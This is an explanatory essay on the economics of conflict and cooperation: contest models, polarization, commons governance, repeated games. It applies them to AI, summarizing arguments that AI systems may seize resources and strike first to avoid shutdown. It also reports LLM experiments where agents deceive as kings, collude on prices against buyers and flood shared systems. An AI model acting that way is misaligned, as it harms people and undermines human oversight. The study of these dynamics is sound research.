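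Neither side gains by holding back alone. If A cut its spending to 15, its chance of winning would fall to 37.5% and its expected gain would fall from 25 to 22.5. An agreement to spend nothing wouldn't last either, because each side could then win the whole prize with a token effort. Waste grows with the number of contestants, and ten equal rivals for the same prize would spend 9 each, or 90 altogether.

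In the model, a wider gap between objectives can also increase waste on its own. Suppose A and B are political parties competing to set a policy, and each values its own policy at 100 and the other's at 60. Each has 40 at stake, so each spends 10. If their objectives diverge until each values the other's policy at 20, the stake rises to 80 and each spends 20. The waste doubles even though their information, their strength and their ability to make promises are the same as before.

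How much they waste depends on how effort turns into victory. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, use a more general formula in which A wins with probability x^m/(x^m + y^m), where m measures how strongly extra effort improves the odds. When m is no more than 1, each side spends mV/4, so if m is a half, together they waste only a quarter of the prize. Jack Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, considers contests in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. An unarmed side then has some chance against a lightly armed one, and if the prize is small enough, neither side arms.

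In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these formulas from real conflicts, so the predicted directions of effects are more reliable than the predicted sizes. *War and Conflict in Economics*, a review of this literature, finds that laboratory and field data often confirm the basic predictions but also raise problems for economists' usual models of conflict.

### Producing and seizing

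In the basic contest, the prize already exists. Hirshleifer also studied contests in which the contestants have to produce it. *The Dark Side of the Force* compares their choice to that of a runner, who can win a race by going faster or by tripping an opponent.

Suppose A and B each have 100 units of labour, which they can use to produce goods or make weapons. They then fight, and the winner takes all the goods. More weapons improve a side's odds but leave less to win. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, then in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's equilibrium each side puts 50 units of labour into weapons. Together they produce 100 units of goods instead of the 200 they could have produced without weapons, and each side gets 50 on average.

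If A has 140 units of labour and B has 60, each still puts 50 into weapons and has an even chance of winning. B devotes most of its labour to fighting because most of what it can win is A's output. Each expects to end up with 50, so B loses 10 and A loses 90 compared with what they would have if property were secure. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, used this tendency to explain why poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones, and why political struggles can redistribute income from rich to poor. The richer side gains ground only if greater fighting effort is decisive enough.

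The more productive side is at a disadvantage in this model. If A produces four times as much per unit of labour as B, A gives up four times as many goods as B for each weapon it makes. A therefore makes half as many weapons as B and wins only one time in three. Garfinkel and Skaperdas connect this result with the long periods of history when kings and knights lived better than workers.

These results depend on insecure property as well as opposed objectives. If a court reliably protected what each side produced, A and B would make no weapons, though each would still like to have the other's goods. Skaperdas and Vaidya reply that police, courts and guards always use up resources too. They conclude that conflict and its prevention waste far more than economists usually attribute to taxes and trade barriers, even in rich countries. But they also find that this waste varies widely with the law,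 the strength of the state and social norms, so opposed objectives alone can't explain why one society wastes so much more than another.

### From individuals to groups

A group can have a lot at stake and still not fight for it. If ten thousand people would benefit from their side's victory, each would prefer to let the others fight. This free-riding weakens the link between what a group wants and what it does.

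Esteban and Ray (2011), in *Linking Conflict to Inequality and Polarization*, built a contest model in which group members can free-ride. Each person chooses how much to contribute, and each extra unit is a greater burden than the last. A group's chance of winning is its share of all contributions. A number α, between 0 and 1, measures the group's cohesion. At 0, members care only about their own payoffs, and at 1 they weight every other member's payoff equally with their own. High cohesion could come from loyalty or from leaders who can reward and punish. If α is 0 and the population is large, people contribute almost nothing, however much the groups' objectives differ.

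A cohesive group's behavior depends on the kind of prize. A public prize, such as the choice of an official religion, affects everyone, and each member of the winning group enjoys it in full, however large the group. The distance between groups i and j, written δ_ij, is what a member of i loses if j's preferred choice prevails instead of i's own. The winners divide a private prize, such as oil revenue, among themselves, so each member of a larger group gets less. A losing group gets nothing whichever other group wins, so distance doesn't matter for private prizes.

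Two indices summarize how a population is divided. If n_i is group i's share of the population, they are

polarization: P = Σ_i Σ_j n_i² n_j δ_ij

fractionalization: F = Σ_i n_i(1 − n_i)

Fractionalization is the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different groups. Kierans and colleagues calculate their misalignment score the same way, with incompatible goals in place of groups. Esteban and Ray show that, in a large population, the intensity of conflict depends approximately on α[λP + (1 − λ)F], where α is group cohesion, λ is the share of the prize that is public, P is polarization and F is fractionalization. If each person's cost rises with the square of their contribution, the average contribution is roughly proportional to the square root of this expression.

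Group size counts twice in polarization because a larger group has more people to contribute and, if the group is cohesive, each member has more fellow members to fight for. When the prize is private, the second effect disappears, because doubling the group's size halves each member's share. This leaves n_i multiplied by n_j, and summing that product over all pairs of groups gives fractionalization.

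If one population is split into two halves and another into ten equal groups, with a distance of 1 between any two groups, polarization is 2 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.25 in the first and 10 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.09 in the second. Fractionalization is higher in the second.

| Population | Polarization | Fractionalization |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ten groups of 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model therefore predicts that the first population will fight harder over an official religion and the second over oil. A population split into 90% and 10% has a polarization of only 0.09, so high polarization requires groups that are large as well as few. Doubling every distance doubles polarization but leaves fractionalization unchanged, so a wider gap between what groups want intensifies a fight over public choices but not one over money, which they all want.

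The formula is an approximation that assumes each group's chance of winning matches its share of the population. In the full model, small groups try harder per person for a private prize and large groups try harder for a public one. Esteban and Ray checked the approximation with simulated societies, mostly of five groups. Its correlation with the exact result was above 0.96 in all but one of the sets of simulations they report. The exception was a set where the prize was entirely public, with a correlation of 0.88.

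A more serious limit is that the model assumes a conflict is already under way. Esteban and Ray warn against using it to explain why civil wars start, because the prospect of a very severe conflict may deter people from starting one. A polarized society could then have fewer conflicts but worse ones. The model also takes the groups as given, so it doesn't explain why people line up by religion, for example, rather than by income. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, found that these indices are related to conflict across countries.

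### Why an AI system might take instead of trade

So far, the parties have wanted the same goods or cared about the same policy, but agents with unrelated aims can also come into conflict. Suppose one AI system is trying to prove theorems and another to cure a disease. Neither objects to the other's goal, but both could use more computers and electricity. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would try to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both would help them achieve it. Nick Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence. If it is right, objectives that merely differ become opposed once the agents compete for the means to achieve them.

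Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. A single agent acts in a universe divided into regions. Its resources determine what it can do in each region, and some of its actions bring in more resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives each region's final state, and it always carries out the best plan available. People live in one of the regions, and the agent may not care what happens there.

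In the model, every best plan takes new resources from that region if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to extract them without a net loss of the resources it already has, as when solar panels produce at least as much energy as it took to build them. The new resources must also let it achieve something elsewhere that it couldn't achieve without outside resources. Suppose the highest utility it can get from elsewhere is 100 without them and 108 with them. Even if the agent cares about the region, it will still take the resources as long as nothing that happens there could change its utility by 8 or more.

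A toy example shows why an agent that cares about a region may still destroy what its inhabitants value. Each region is a row of bits (ones or zeros). The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible but weights some regions more than others. If it gives a region no weight and there is enough left to improve elsewhere, it destroys all the region's bits or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it destroys zeros or turns them into ones, leaving at most one zero. Inhabitants who wanted a particular pattern of ones and zeros would lose it either way. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that, to avoid this, the agent must value roughly what the inhabitants value or not be this kind of maximizer.

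On this view, an agent whose objectives oppose people's would still trade with them as long as trade brought in more than taking. If trade would yield 50, and the agent could seize 80 while losing 10 in the process, it would seize. If people could raise that loss to 40, it would trade. The agent takes when it is so strong that people can't stop it or inflict a large enough loss, and when nothing in its own goals counts against taking.

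The prediction of force therefore rests mainly on an assumption about power. The theorems show that the agent will obtain resources from the region, which it could do by buying them. The model has no rival who arms in response, whereas in a contest A's gain depends on how much B spends. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model includes other agents only as far as the first agent can predict their actions. They also acknowledge that no real system can search every possible plan, although they expect a powerful one to find a plan that obtains resources if it can. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, questions how much these and similar theorems reveal about the danger from AI.

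### Peace with weapons

In the basic model, two contestants who each spend V/4 would both prefer to split the prize and spend nothing, but neither can make an offer. The model therefore assumes the failure to settle that the bargaining view tries to explain.

Defenders of the contest view can accept that the two sides would usually settle, but point out that both would still have used resources on weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas study two sides that first choose how much to arm and then decide whether to fight or divide what they have produced. In a simple example, A and B each have 100 units of labour, and war would destroy 40% of the goods. The table shows what happens when both correctly expect war, or one of several kinds of peace.

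| What both sides expect | Labour each puts into weapons | Goods each can expect |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 30 |
| A division in proportion to strength | 50 | 50 |
| An equal split of what peace saves | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| An enforceable ban on weapons | 0 | 100 |

If A and B divide the goods in proportion to strength, they arm as heavily as they would for war, because an extra weapon gains them as much in bargaining as in fighting. They arm less if each gets what it could expect from war plus half of what peace saves (also Nash's solution in this case), because weapons then affect only part of the division. They still put more than a third of their labour into weapons that nobody uses. Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggest that social norms against making threats could reduce this waste further, even without a government.

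The ban would be best for both sides, but someone would have to enforce it. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) gives an example in which the two sides can't bargain. A side can conquer its neighbour only if it has a high level of weapons and the neighbour has a low one, while a medium level is enough for defence. If neither side plans to attack, neither will pay for a high level. Both are then safe with a low level, which is cheaper. But once both have disarmed to a low level, either may gain by building up its forces and attacking. If so, peace isn't stable at any level of weapons.

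As Powell noted, the cost of staying armed can even make war the better option. Suppose A and B contest a prize of 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy a tenth of both prizes and eliminate the loser, so the winner would get 180 and wouldn't need to arm next year. If they settle, they will have to arm again next year, at a joint cost of 45 in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model. That leaves 155 to share, and no division of 155 gives both sides as much as an even chance of 180. With these numbers, they would fight whenever war would destroy less than a fifth of the prizes. If they cared only half as much about next year, they would fight only if it destroyed less than a seventh. Concern for the future makes war more likely here because the winner saves on weapons later.

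This example is also consistent with the bargaining view, because it is a commitment problem. If A and B could make a binding promise not to arm next year, they would have 200 to share and no reason to fight. The contest model also explains why the promise is worth so much and why breaking it is tempting. Baliga and Sjöström note that if the dispute goes on forever, fear of retaliation may be enough to sustain an unspoken agreement not to arm.

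A deal also has to hold when one side could launch a surprise attack. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2006) models war as a series of battles, with a chance for the two sides to negotiate before each one. The threat of a long war would deter a surprise attack, but the attacker knows that the victim would prefer to make peace again as soon as possible. This makes the threat hard to believe, so an early settlement may not hold.

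### Avoidance and mutual benefit

Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss several critics who doubt that powerful agents with different goals would fight. J. Storrs Hall expected advanced AI systems to behave ethically because they would gain from trade. Frank Tipler thought resources were so abundant that such systems would leave humanity alone.

Agents with different objectives sometimes avoid or tolerate each other instead of fighting. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Swimmers mostly avoid jellyfish and don't try to exterminate them. Criminal gangs often look for new markets because destroying a rival would be harder, especially once the rival has nothing left to lose. An agent that becomes more capable also gets better at avoiding others and cooperating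 with them, so greater ability doesn't by itself make attack the best choice.

Peaceful relations are common in nature, but this is weak evidence about how agents that want the same things will get along. Most pairs of species have little to compete over, and mutual benefit depends on each side having something the other can't easily replace. People protect bees because they need pollination, and might protect them less if machines could do it cheaply. The same reasoning applies to human labour in Mohseni's model. People have also destroyed many rainforest species that they had nothing against, because they wanted the land.

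Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar reply to the argument from abundance. An AI system might find far more energy in space than on Earth, but it could still take both. Every square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold around a hundred million joules. A system that didn't care about the people living there would leave this energy alone only if taking it would be a net loss.

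## The view that incentives and enforcement decide, whatever the objectives

In the contest models, two sides would stop arming if a court reliably protected their property. People who hold the social dilemma view apply the same reasoning to cooperation in general. They think peace depends on changing the consequences of each choice rather than what anyone wants. They expect agents who want the same kind of thing to ruin each other if each gains by taking and nobody stops them, and agents with opposed aims to cooperate if they would lose more than they gain by cheating.

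### Contributing to a common pot

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot. An experimenter multiplies the pot by some factor and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Suppose four people have 20 each and the factor is 1.6. If everyone gives everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each person receives 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. But a person who gives 1 gets back only 0.4 of it. If one person keeps their 20 while the other three give everything, that person ends up with 44 and the three contributors end up with 24 each.

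In general, if each of n people starts with e, person i gives c_i and the factor is r, then person i ends up with

e − c_i + (r/n) Σ_j c_j

Giving is good for the group when r is greater than 1 and bad for the giver when r is less than n, so any r between 1 and n produces a dilemma. The dilemma does not depend on different tastes, since all four people want more money for themselves.

A fine of 0.7 for each unit withheld would make giving profitable without making anyone more generous. But someone has to collect the fine, and a member who polices the others bears the whole cost and gets only a share of the benefit, so enforcement is also a public good. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter studied this problem in 2000 by letting members pay to reduce each other's earnings after each round. Contributions fell over ten rounds without that option but did not fall with it, even when the experimenters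 reshuffled the groups every round. A purely selfish person in a reshuffled group would never pay to punish, so the enforcement depended partly on what people wanted, including a wish to get back at free-riders.

### Meeting again

Selfish agents can enforce cooperation themselves if they expect to meet again. When two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 in each round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if the players are impatient or if the relationship may end.

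Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. If the players care about the future as much as the present, a 50% chance that each round is followed by another is enough to meet this condition.

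Milder punishments work only if players are more patient. In tit for tat, a player copies the other's move from the previous round. Defecting once against it and then cooperating again yields 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3, so tit for tat deters this only if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, which means δ must be at least 2/3. If selfish players know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. They therefore can't reward or punish what happened in the round before, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

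Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes cooperation between enemies on the Western Front. Although their armies were still trying to defeat each other, British and German units that faced each other for months often fired at predictable times and places to do little harm. Each retaliated when the other broke the pattern. Commanders eventually undermined these truces by ordering raids, which soldiers could not fake as easily as they could miss on purpose.

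Many such arrangements can be stable. According to the folk theorem for repeated games, if players are patient enough and can see what the others do, almost any feasible set of average payoffs can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player can guarantee itself 1. An average of 3 each meets this condition, and so does an arrangement in which both cooperate in odd rounds and A exploits B in even ones, which gives A an average of 4 and B 1.5. If δ is at least about 0.85, B accepts this arrangement because refusing would bring only 1. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

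The social dilemma view has a serious gap. Incentives determine which outcomes can last, but two pairs of players with the same payoffs and patience may settle into opposite outcomes because they expect different things of each other.

### Larger groups and poor information

The threshold of 1/2 applies when players notice every defection and never mistake anything else for one. If they notice a defection only with probability q, punishment is less likely, and δ must be at least 1/(1 + q). The threshold rises to 2/3 if half of all defections go unnoticed, and to about 0.91 if nine in ten do.

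False alarms can also end cooperation. If each of two players has a 1% chance per round of seeming to defect by accident, and both punish forever, their cooperation lasts about fifty rounds on average. In a group of fifty with the same individual risk, where everyone stops cooperating at the first apparent defection, the chance of at least one accident is about 39% per round, and cooperation lasts two or three rounds on average. Temporary punishments let the group recover but deter less.

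Group size also affects the δ needed for cooperation. In the public goods game, if everyone stops giving once anyone holds back, cooperation among selfish players requires δ to be at least (n − r)/[r(n − 1)]. With a factor of 1.6, this is 0.5 for four people and 0.6 for sixteen. The effect is larger when people meet in pairs, because members of a larger group meet each partner less often. If two partners meet only every tenth round, retaliation comes ten rounds later, so δ must be about 0.93 per round for the threat to deter as strongly as it would with a δ of 0.5 if they met every round. Large groups can cooperate more easily if news of an offence reaches people other than the victim.

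### Commons that govern themselves

The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a pasture will overgraze it, because each herder gets the whole benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. He thought the remedy was either private ownership or government control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases, some of them centuries old, in which the users had found their own remedy.

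In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 allowed no citizen to graze more cows on the common alp than he could feed over the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting the cows. Fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. Anyone who fished out of turn would be caught by the fisher whose turn it was. In the irrigation districts around Valencia, farmers waiting for water watched the farmer ahead of them, and a court of elected irrigators settled disputes in public every week.

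These arrangements made cheating easy to see and, in the long run, unprofitable, without requiring farmers or fishers to want less. Ostrom identified eight features that the lasting cases tended to share, and several correspond to terms in the repeated game. Clear limits on who may use the resource mean that today's users will meet again. Monitors who answer to the users raise the chance of detection. Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences keep a mistake from destroying cooperation.

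Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they show that self-government can work but not how often it does. In one of the failures she described, at Bodrum in Turkey, small boats, trawlers and charter operators used the same waters for different purposes, never agreed on rules like Alanya's, and overfished. Differing objectives can thus make enforcement harder to set up, even where it would work once it existed.

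### How groups keep the peace

In 1996 James Fearon and David Laitin built a model to explain why ethnic groups who live side by side cooperate far more often than they fight. In it, people meet in random pairs, within or across groups, and each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma. People know how members of their own group have behaved in the past, so they can punish individual cheats. But they can't tell members of the other group apart, and someone cheated by one of them knows only which group the offender came from.

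Two groups can stay at peace because their members fear a spiral of retaliation. If one member of group A cheats a member of group B, everyone in B stops cooperating with everyone in A, and A responds in kind. Nobody cheats because everybody expects this response. Peace can also rest on in-group policing, in which B ignores the offence and relies on A to identify and punish the culprit.

With the payoffs used above, policing within groups deters cheating better than a spiral does when contact between groups is rare. Suppose people meet members of their own group in 80% of rounds and outsiders in 20%. After a spiral, an offender still gets 3 in meetings with his own group but only 1 with outsiders, so he averages 2.6 instead of 3. That loss outweighs a one-time gain of 2 only if δ is at least 0.83. If his own group shuns him instead, he gets only 1 in meetings with them. Even if he goes on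 cheating outsiders for 5 each time, he averages 1.8, so a δ of about 0.63 is enough to deter him.

Policing also limits the damage from mistakes. A misunderstanding between two people can end cooperation between thousands under the spiral, but under policing the damage is limited to one person. However, policing requires a group to find its own offenders and punish them for harming outsiders, and the outsiders have to trust that it will. Neither equilibrium depends on how far apart the groups' objectives are.

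### Experiments with AI agents

Leibo and colleagues called their apple-gathering game a sequential social dilemma because its agents cooperate or defect through a course of behavior rather than a single move. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested large language models (LLMs) on a similar dilemma in a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known version, five agents fish a lake whose stock doubles each month up to a limit and collapses if they leave too little. Most models emptied the lake, and even the best prevented a collapse in fewer than 54% of runs. Experiments in 2026 have kept this kind of commons and changed the institutions that govern it.

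One change is to make power unequal. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each agent can take up to $30 a round, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. A full pool therefore refills completely if the agents together take no more than $60. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. For every $3 an agent takes, it earns one point, but each of the four agents, including the taker, loses three quarters of a point from its share of what remains. Overall, the taker gains a quarter of a point and the group loses two points, which is the same incentive structure as in the public goods game.

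In one variant, three workers choose first, and a boss chooses after seeing what they took. In another, a king replaces the boss and may take everything left. In the last, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the pool survived all twelve rounds, with five runs per entry.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
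|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models that Borah tested, unequal power cut the survival rate by as much as 87%. The same models were used in every variant, which favors the view that the arrangement matters more than the agent. But equal agents mostly held back even though taking more would have benefited them in every round, and the presence of a boss ruined several groups even though the boss could take no more than a worker could. Both results fit that view less well. In surviving runs with GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share, much as selfish players are expected to do when they know the game is about to end.

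Elected leaders can also help. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim. In each cycle, candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive propose a harvesting policy, and the agents vote. The agents then fish in private. Only the winner sees what everyone took, and may report it falsely. Across several strong models, elected leadership raised the group's welfare by 55.4% and the resource's survival time by 128.6%. The agents most often elected candidates who cared about the group's total reward.

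An elected leader in this simulation can't stop anyone from overfishing, so stronger enforcement didn't cause the improvement. The folk theorem suggests that restraint and collapse can both be equilibria when a resource grows back. Hearing and voting on a policy may have helped by giving each agent a reason to expect restraint from the others.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents make binding rules. Five agents share a fishery for twelve rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. They write laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, impose fines, transfer savings or expel a member. Laws passed by majority vote take effect automatically. Rehm ran each of eight models five times under every condition.

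When the lake could yield 50 units a round and the agents needed 35, self-government raised the share of runs in which the community survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75.0%. That difference could be due to chance, because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the yield fell to 28 units, less than the agents needed, the share was zero without laws and 2.5% with them. A treasury stocked in advance with 100 units raised the share to 27.5%, nearly always with all five members still in the group.

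The agents who ran short had the means to enforce a solution but wouldn't vote for it. Laws that expelled a member made up a fair part of all proposals, but only 1.6% of them passed when a preview named the victim. In a controlled test, voters approved the same law 8% of the time when the preview named who would be removed at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would come later and the preview showed no victim. One model approved its own expulsion laws 85% of the time when they fell on another agent and 3% of the time when they fell on itself. In a separate test, one sentence of framing raised the share of agents who accepted their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Enforcement could decide the outcome only after the agents had agreed to it, and their agreement depended on their dispositions and on how the choice was presented.

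Overuse doesn't always follow from selfish incentives either. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a small GPT, Gemini or Grok model manage homes with solar power. Each was to keep its own electricity running. The copies couldn't communicate, and they shared a store of energy that replenished fastest when partly full. When the store could cover their combined needs, all three kinds of model preserved it. But when their needs exceeded the fastest rate of replenishment by 20%, they requested 1.04 to 1.48 times that rate. By rounds five to seven the store had fallen below its most productive level, and their own supply then suffered.

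The researchers calculated that perfectly selfish planners in the models' position, with a discount factor of 0.95, would have sustained the store without any enforcement. The models behaved like planners who cared much less about later rounds. Changing the incentives might have helped, but the existing ones already favored restraint for anyone who looked far enough ahead.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Claude agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a place thirty times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests. The agents all had the same kind of goal, and each extra request helped its sender and hurt the others, as in a contest where rivals' efforts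 mostly cancel out.

Anthropic also ran a market in which three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. Their objectives were opposed because a customer won by one seller was lost to the rest. When the sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list. In both cases they cooperated at the buyers' expense. They could see each other's prices and would meet again, and under the folk theorem rivals can cooperate in those conditions.

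Developers of AI systems, unlike a village, can rewrite the objectives as well as the rules. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, trained pairs of programs to harvest apples from a shared tree that could die out. They ranked past games by how well the pair withstood and recovered from disruptions, and used the ranking to work out a reward that favored such play. Programs that learned from a mixture of this reward and their own harvest kept the tree alive more often. This supports the importance of incentives, but a learning program's reward also shapes its objectives, so the experiment can't separate the effect of changing one from the effect of changing the other.

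### Whether stronger reasoning helps

Better reasoning could make selfish players either less or more cooperative. It shows them that giving lowers their own payoff in a single public goods game, but that taking too much in a repeated game will lose them more later. Leibo and colleagues found a similar split in 2017, when programs with larger neural networks became more aggressive in the apple game, where attacking a rival takes skill, and more cooperative in a hunting game, where cooperating takes skill.

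Results with language models are also mixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models played a repeated public goods game in which they could join a group whose members were able to punish and reward each other. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, often became free-riders, while some models without this ability kept contributions high. In Borah's experiment, the reasoning model o4-mini was the only one of the six in the table to ruin the pool among equals. But when Rehm switched on extended reasoning in the fishery that couldn't feed everyone, survival without starvation rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, though in all of these successes the agents had reduced the size of the group.

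A group of good reasoners may also fail because they reason alike. Anthropic found that Claude agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment, although they could talk to each other. It concluded that greater intelligence doesn't produce coordination by itself. The experiments are consistent with that, and they also suggest that intelligence helps most in cases like the energy store, where restraint is beneficial and an agent only has to recognize that.

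### Changing the game between humans and AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies this view to war between humans and AGIs, which Goldstein also analyses with bargaining models. The law treats an AGI as property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and police and courts would side with the owner. Because the AGI expects this, it has reason to strike first.

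In their model, each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The payoffs are 1,000 times those in the prisoner's dilemma above, so each side gets 3,000 from peace and 1,000 from war, and a lone attacker gets 5,000. Repeating the game can't sustain peace, because a disempowered side can't retaliate. Criminal penalties wouldn't deter the AI either, since it already expects to be shut down.

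A legal right not to be deleted would help only in some versions of the game. Suppose the right guarantees an AI a payoff of 1,500 if it obeys while humans exploit it, and leaves the humans 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by rebelling, which brings 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which brings them 3,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would no longer gain from exploiting the AI. They would have to give up at least 1,000 to make it obey, which would leave them at most 2,999. Honoring the right also lowers the humans' payoff each time, so an AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep honoring it.

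Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. A contract not to attack would be unenforceable, because no court would survive the attack. But courts could enforce small trades. An AI might agree to invent a vaccine in return for computing time, for example, and a court could order either side to pay if it cheated. Suppose each trade earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from an attack, and neither has had to adopt the other's goals.

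They support the argument with evidence from human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. Israelis randomly assigned to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings suggest that trade can ease conflict, but relations between human groups rarely change as fast as relations with AI might.

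The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if the sides are patient enough. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor between trades, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of trades is enough. Sides that trade every day can discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but sides that trade once a year must discount it by less than 0.06%. The proposal therefore works only if trade is large or frequent enough relative to what an attack could win.

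Contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium even when there is enough trade to sustain peace. A side that expects the other to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If trade is worth a total of 6,000 to each side, each should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so. Larger gains from trade lower this threshold, to 10% when trade is worth 14,000, but never to zero.

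The model also treats humanity as one player. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that when a company shuts down a disobedient AI, it keeps most of the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else. This is a social dilemma among humans, and contracts with AI systems would not by themselves resolve it.

Trade also requires that humans continue to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI better than humans at every task could still gain by leaving some tasks to them and spending its own time on more valuable ones. Mohseni's model suggests that this protects humans less as AI becomes able to produce nearly as much without them. Trade may also speed up that change. An AI that earns computing power from each contract grows stronger as it trades, but the model keeps the value of an attack fixed at 5,000. If humans expect the balance of power to shift against them,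 they have reason to break off trade early, as Powell found for other declining powers, and the AI has reason to expect them to do so.

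## The view that agents sort themselves into lasting groups

The models so far fix who deals with whom. The fishers all share one lake, and the two armies cannot avoid each other. In practice, people often choose their partners by changing jobs, founding parties, moving house or redrawing borders, and people who leave a group need not fight its remaining members. Models of these choices predict which groups will form and whether they will last. In several, groups separate even though their members all want the same kind of thing.

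### Coalitions

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a general theory of such choices around a characteristic function, v. For each coalition S, v(S) is the total that its members can secure by acting together. The core is the set of divisions from which no coalition could break away and make all its members better off, so the members of every coalition S must together receive at least v(S).

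Suppose A, B and C divide 100 by majority vote. One player alone cannot secure anything, while any two can vote themselves the whole 100. A division is therefore in the core only if every pair of players receives at least 100 between them. Adding up the conditions for the three pairs counts each player twice, so twice the total must be at least 300, and the total at least 150. The players have only 100 to divide, so the core is empty.

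Any majority can be outbid. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C can offer B 60 and keep 40. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers C 50, and the bidding can go on forever. This happens because any two players can take everything from the third. If two players alone could secure only 60, an equal split among all three would give each pair about 67, so no pair would gain by leaving.

Other characteristic functions produce a lasting division. Suppose A and B can make 100 together, and so can C and D, but any mixed pair can make only 40. Larger groups make no more than the pairs inside them. If everyone receives 50, A and C would have to give up 100 between them to share 40, so the two pairs stay as they are. They stay separate because each agent can make far more with its current partner than with an outsider, and a merger would add nothing. If all four could make 250 together, they would have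 a reason to merge.

The core doesn't account for players' foresight. In the majority game, B might turn down C's offer of 60, knowing that if B accepted, A would win C over and leave B with nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution lets any pair share equally and exclude the third player, but it doesn't determine which pair will form.

### Choosing companions

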